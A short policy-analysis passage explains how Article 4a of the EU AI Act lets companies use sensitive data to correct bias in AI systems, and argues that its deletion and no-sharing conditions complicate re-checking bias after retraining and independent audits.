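The omnibus addressed this conflict by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. The article, which already applies, allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission to those who make or use other AI systems, which would include chatbots and recommenders, and specifically mentions biases that arise where outputs influence later inputs. It does not require anyone to look for bias in these other systems.

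A company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must control access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions answer much of the privacy objection, but two of them cause problems when a model is retrained repeatedly. If a company deletes the data after correcting a bias, it can't use them to check whether the bias returns in the next generation of the model. And because it can't share the data, an outside auditor would have to collect new data or rely on the company's own figures. A reference set of volunteers who consent to repeated testing and outside audits could avoid both problems, although volunteers may not be typical of their group.
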